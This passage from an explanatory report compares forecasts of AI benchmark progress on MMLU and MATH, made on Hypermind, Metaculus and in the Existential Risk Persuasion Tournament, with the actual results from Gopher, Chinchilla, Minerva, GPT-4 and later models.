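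Google's Minerva showed in June 2022 how much those methods could add. Its developers further trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva wrote out its solutions step by step. PaLM had scored 8.8% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With the same number of parameters, Minerva scored 33.6%, and 50.3% when it solved each problem many times and gave the most common answer.

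Reinforcement learning brought a larger gain. In this method, a model tries many solutions and is trained to favour those that reach the right answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that such training had raised one model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%, again without changing the model's size. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model that reasons at length before answering reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

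Rae and colleagues' prediction was therefore right about scale alone, at least for models that answer immediately. But developers quickly stopped relying on scale alone, so the prediction was a poor guide to how soon language models would become good at mathematics.

### How small a model can reach 60%

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget and leaves out the cost of using the model afterwards. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers often train it on much more text than the ratio suggests. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) calculates that OLMo-7B, an open research model, was trained on 17.5 times Chinchilla's recommended amount of text, and Meta's Llama 3 70B on more than ten times.

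The model size needed for a given MMLU score has since fallen. Du and colleagues note that Meta's LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3 with less computation because it was trained on more tokens and better-filtered text. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, released in April 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters, scored about 69%. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, from 2025, has about 1/165 as many parameters as Gopher and reached 62.6% before any fine-tuning.

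Training such a model does not necessarily take much less computation. Qwen3-1.7B compensated for its fewer parameters with more text, and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × 1.7 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 3.7 × 10²³ operations, almost three quarters of Gopher's total. Phi-3-mini was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which required about 15% of Gopher's computation. Microsoft attributed its performance to heavily filtered web pages and text generated by other models. Newer training text also contains more leaked MMLU questions, so some of the apparent gain in efficiency may be memorisation.

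## How the result compared with the Hypermind forecasts

### The contest

In August 2021, four months before DeepMind announced Gopher, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Steinhardt had also helped create MMLU. Forecasters had to predict the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks were MMLU, the MATH competition problems, a video-recognition test called Something Something v2, and a version of the CIFAR-10 image test with pictures altered to fool the model. Two more questions were about the computing power that countries and organisations would use.

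Each of the six questions carried $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years. Forecasters entered a whole probability distribution instead of a single number. Contests of this kind typically use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. One simple rule penalises the square of the error. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that the MMLU record will pass 55%, and reports a probability q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the record passes 55% and q² if it doesn't, so the expected penalty is:

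0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²

This is lowest, at 0.21, when q is 0.7. Claiming certainty raises it to 0.30, and retreating to 50% raises it to 0.25.

Metaculus, another forecasting platform, reproduces Hypermind's rules in its copy of the MMLU question, *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*. Models trained specifically on MMLU data were not eligible. A score counted if a published paper or a company's official channel had reported it by the deadline, even if the model stayed private. Gopher therefore counted from 8 December 2021, although DeepMind had trained it a year earlier. Forecasters had to predict when companies would publish their results as well as how good the models would be.

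The existing MMLU record was 48.9%, and Steinhardt thought the crowd expected surprisingly fast progress on both MMLU and MATH. There was little reason at the time to suspect that forecasters were underestimating progress. A July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions with known outcomes, cited by Open Philanthropy, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected progress sooner than it came.

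### Gopher and the average forecast

Rae and colleagues compared Gopher with the forecasts as they stood in September 2021. On average, forecasters expected a record of 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Gopher's 60.0% exceeded the June 2022 forecast by 2.9 points, almost seven months early.

A straight line between the two forecasts gives an idea of how early Gopher was:

(60.0 − 57.1) ÷ (63.4 − 57.1) = 2.9 ÷ 6.3 ≈ 0.46

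The line reaches 60.0% in mid-December 2022, 46% of the way through the year between the two dates, so Gopher was about a year ahead of the average forecast. A second line, from the 48.9% record of August 2021 to the 57.1% forecast for June 2022, is at about 52% in early December 2021, 8 points below Gopher. Both comparisons are rough, because records stay flat until a new model comes out and then jump.

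Rae and colleagues give the number of forecasters as 73 in the main text and 77 in an appendix, without explaining the difference. The average forecast for June 2022 is the same in both places, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with Gopher's result.

They also wrote that Gopher "exceeds forecaster expectations". Its score was above the average forecast, but that alone doesn't show that forecasters thought such a score unlikely. About half of all outcomes should land above a good average forecast, and how surprising any one of them is depends on how widely the forecasters spread their probabilities.

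### The June 2022 results

Chinchilla took the record in March 2022, before the first deadline, with a score that Steinhardt recorded as 67.5%. That score was outside the crowd's 90% credible interval, the range that forecasters thought had a 90% chance of containing the result.

That fact also limits how surprising Gopher's score was. If the crowd's distribution was roughly bell-shaped, its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, must have been below 6.3 points, because 57.1 + 1.645 × 6.3 ≈ 67.5. With a standard deviation of 6 points, forecasters would have given a record of 60% or more by June 2022 a chance of about 31%. With 3 points, they would have given it about 17%. Neither figure makes Gopher's score remarkable, although reaching 60% by December was less likely than reaching it by June. Forecasters would have given a record of 67.5% or more a chance of about 4% with a standard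 deviation of 6 points, and less than 0.1% with 3 points.

Chinchilla's result is stronger evidence than Gopher's that forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU, but Gopher's showed earlier that their forecasts were too low. Because the contest counted the best score to date, Gopher's 60% also ruled out any lower result for June 2022.

The other three benchmarks gave mixed results:

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
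|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH result was the other one outside the 90% interval. Forecasters overestimated performance on the altered images. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that models' capabilities were improving faster than their reliability.

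Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline, and raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The MMLU result did not depend on a last-day release, since Chinchilla had been public for three months and even Gopher alone would have exceeded the average forecast.

### Possible excuses

The forecasters' incentives and background may partly explain their error. Steinhardt calculated that the average participant could expect to earn about $80 in prizes per benchmark, or $20 for each year's forecast, too little to pay for much research. Most professional forecasters were also more used to geopolitics than to machine learning.

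Hypermind's interface limited the standard deviation that forecasters could enter. Someone who wanted to allow for a large jump could not always do so, and the combined distribution may have come out too narrow. Eli Lifland, who took part and published forecasts for every question, had complained about the limit at the time. Lifland had expected slower progress on MMLU than the crowd did. After the results came in, Lifland estimated a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the MMLU result inside at least Lifland's own 90% interval, and perhaps the crowd's. Lifland thought the MATH result would very probably have been an outlier anyway. According to *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022*, Lifland finished 70th of 146 in the 2022 round despite two bad misses.

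The limit explains at most part of the error. A wider distribution would have made the crowd look less overconfident, but its average forecast would still have been 10 points too low.

Steinhardt argued that progress had been surprising even allowing for all this. As a check, he had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH record in 2026. The group used software that accepted distributions of any shape. Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt also pointed out that the Hypermind crowd had expected faster progress than he had, and probably faster than most machine-learning researchers would have.

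This reply is good for MATH but weaker for MMLU, where the miss was smaller and Steinhardt had no second forecast to compare. The claim about machine-learning researchers was a guess, because nobody had surveyed them. Steinhardt later conceded that the Hypermind forecasters did not seem especially good at AI questions, or had not tried hard enough.

### The next rounds

In July 2022 forecasters had a chance to correct themselves. Hypermind's median for June 2023 rose to 72.5%. Steinhardt, who this time published a forecast in advance, spent an hour on it with the research group and started from what was already known. Chinchilla held the record, but Minerva did much better on the 19 MMLU subjects in science, technology and mathematics, with about 75% against 54.9%. A model as good as the better of the two in every area would score:

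67.5 + (75 − 54.9) × 19/57 ≈ 74.2%

Hypermind's median of 72.5% was below even the roughly 74% that someone could reach by combining two published advances. Steinhardt said publicly that the median seemed too low. Other likely improvements would add about 5 points to the 74%, bringing the score to 79%. Alternatively, extending the past trend of 1.2 points a month at three quarters of its pace would add 10.8 points over a year, giving 85%. Steinhardt leaned towards 83%, after allowing somewhat for an 18% chance that no record-setting language model would appear that year. The Metaculus crowd gave a similar forecast.

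OpenAI published GPT-4 in March 2023, with a score of 86.4% on the five-shot test. This was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, well within its expected range but far outside Hypermind's. The Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* lists 86.4% as the result and 86.6% as the final median forecast. The close match is not evidence of foresight, because forecasters could look up GPT-4's score by the time of that final median.

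The timing of publication mattered here, as it had with Gopher. One participant in the Hypermind contest knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did, and didn't forecast on the MMLU question for that reason. People inside a company therefore already knew part of what surprised the other forecasters.

The Metaculus crowd of July 2022 also made forecasts for the later dates, and these held up well:

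| Deadline | Who made the forecast, and when | Forecast | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| June 2023 | Hypermind, 2021 | 63.4% | 86.4% |
| June 2023 | Hypermind, July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| June 2023 | Steinhardt, July 2022 | about 83% | 86.4% |
| June 2023 | Metaculus, July 2022 | about 83% | 86.4% |
| June 2024 | Metaculus, July 2022 | 88% | about 90% |
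| June 2025 | Metaculus, July 2022 | 93% | about 92% |

The 2024 figure reflects the 90.0% that Google reported for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, just above the estimate of 89.8% for human experts. For 2025, LLM Stats' *MMLU Leaderboard*, an unofficial compilation, lists OpenAI's o1 at 91.8%. So the original Hypermind forecast for June 2023 was wrong by 23 points, while a forecast made a year later for June 2025 was wrong by about one. The 2022 forecasters knew about Gopher, Chinchilla and Minerva. The later dates were also easier to forecast, because scores near the top of the scale have little room to change.

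The record has barely changed since then. In May 2026, GPT-5 ranked first of 99 models on the same leaderboard, with 92.5%. Several percent of the questions are faulty, so small differences at this level are weak evidence of which model is better.

### Experts and superforecasters

The Hypermind contest leaves open whether better forecasters would have done better. A larger tournament in 2022 provides some evidence. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts in fields such as AI and others "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record. They made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what then happened in AI:

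| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the MMLU result a 25% chance, which was not a bad forecast on its own, since such outcomes happen a quarter of the time. But both groups gave each of the four outcomes less than a 50% chance, and the superforecasters gave the lower probability each time. The same advances in language models led to all four results, so together they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

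General caution about technology does not explain the pattern, because the same people expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Across the 38 questions with known outcomes, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the other group, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

In 2023, Steinhardt ranked the forecasts of MATH and MMLU. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were about equal at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and, last, the Hypermind crowd. The tournament's forecasts were for 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt could not yet check them and judged them against newer Metaculus predictions. Steinhardt also had a personal stake in the ranking, but later results agree with placing the AI experts above the superforecasters.

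### Forecasts of more recent progress

Some later forecasts have been much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted where things would stand at the end of 2025:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
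| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The scores in the second column soon went out of date. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so the forecasts were less bold than they look. Even so, the median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks and too high on one. As with Gopher, forecasters had to guess what companies would publish, and Epoch AI attributes part of the miss on Cybench to forecasters who thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a test of hacking ability.

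These forecasters were unusual in that most had some experience in AI and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Their success shows that people who expect rapid progress could predict a year of it well, but it is little evidence of how well forecasters in general would do. Even this group expected only about half the revenue that the companies reached.

Forecasts can also overestimate AI progress. AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI development speeding up sharply as AI systems took over AI research. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%.

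Most forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Todd's own predictions, which many readers had dismissed as hype in March 2025, were also too low. Todd had assumed that existing trends would continue to the end of 2026, but progress was faster.
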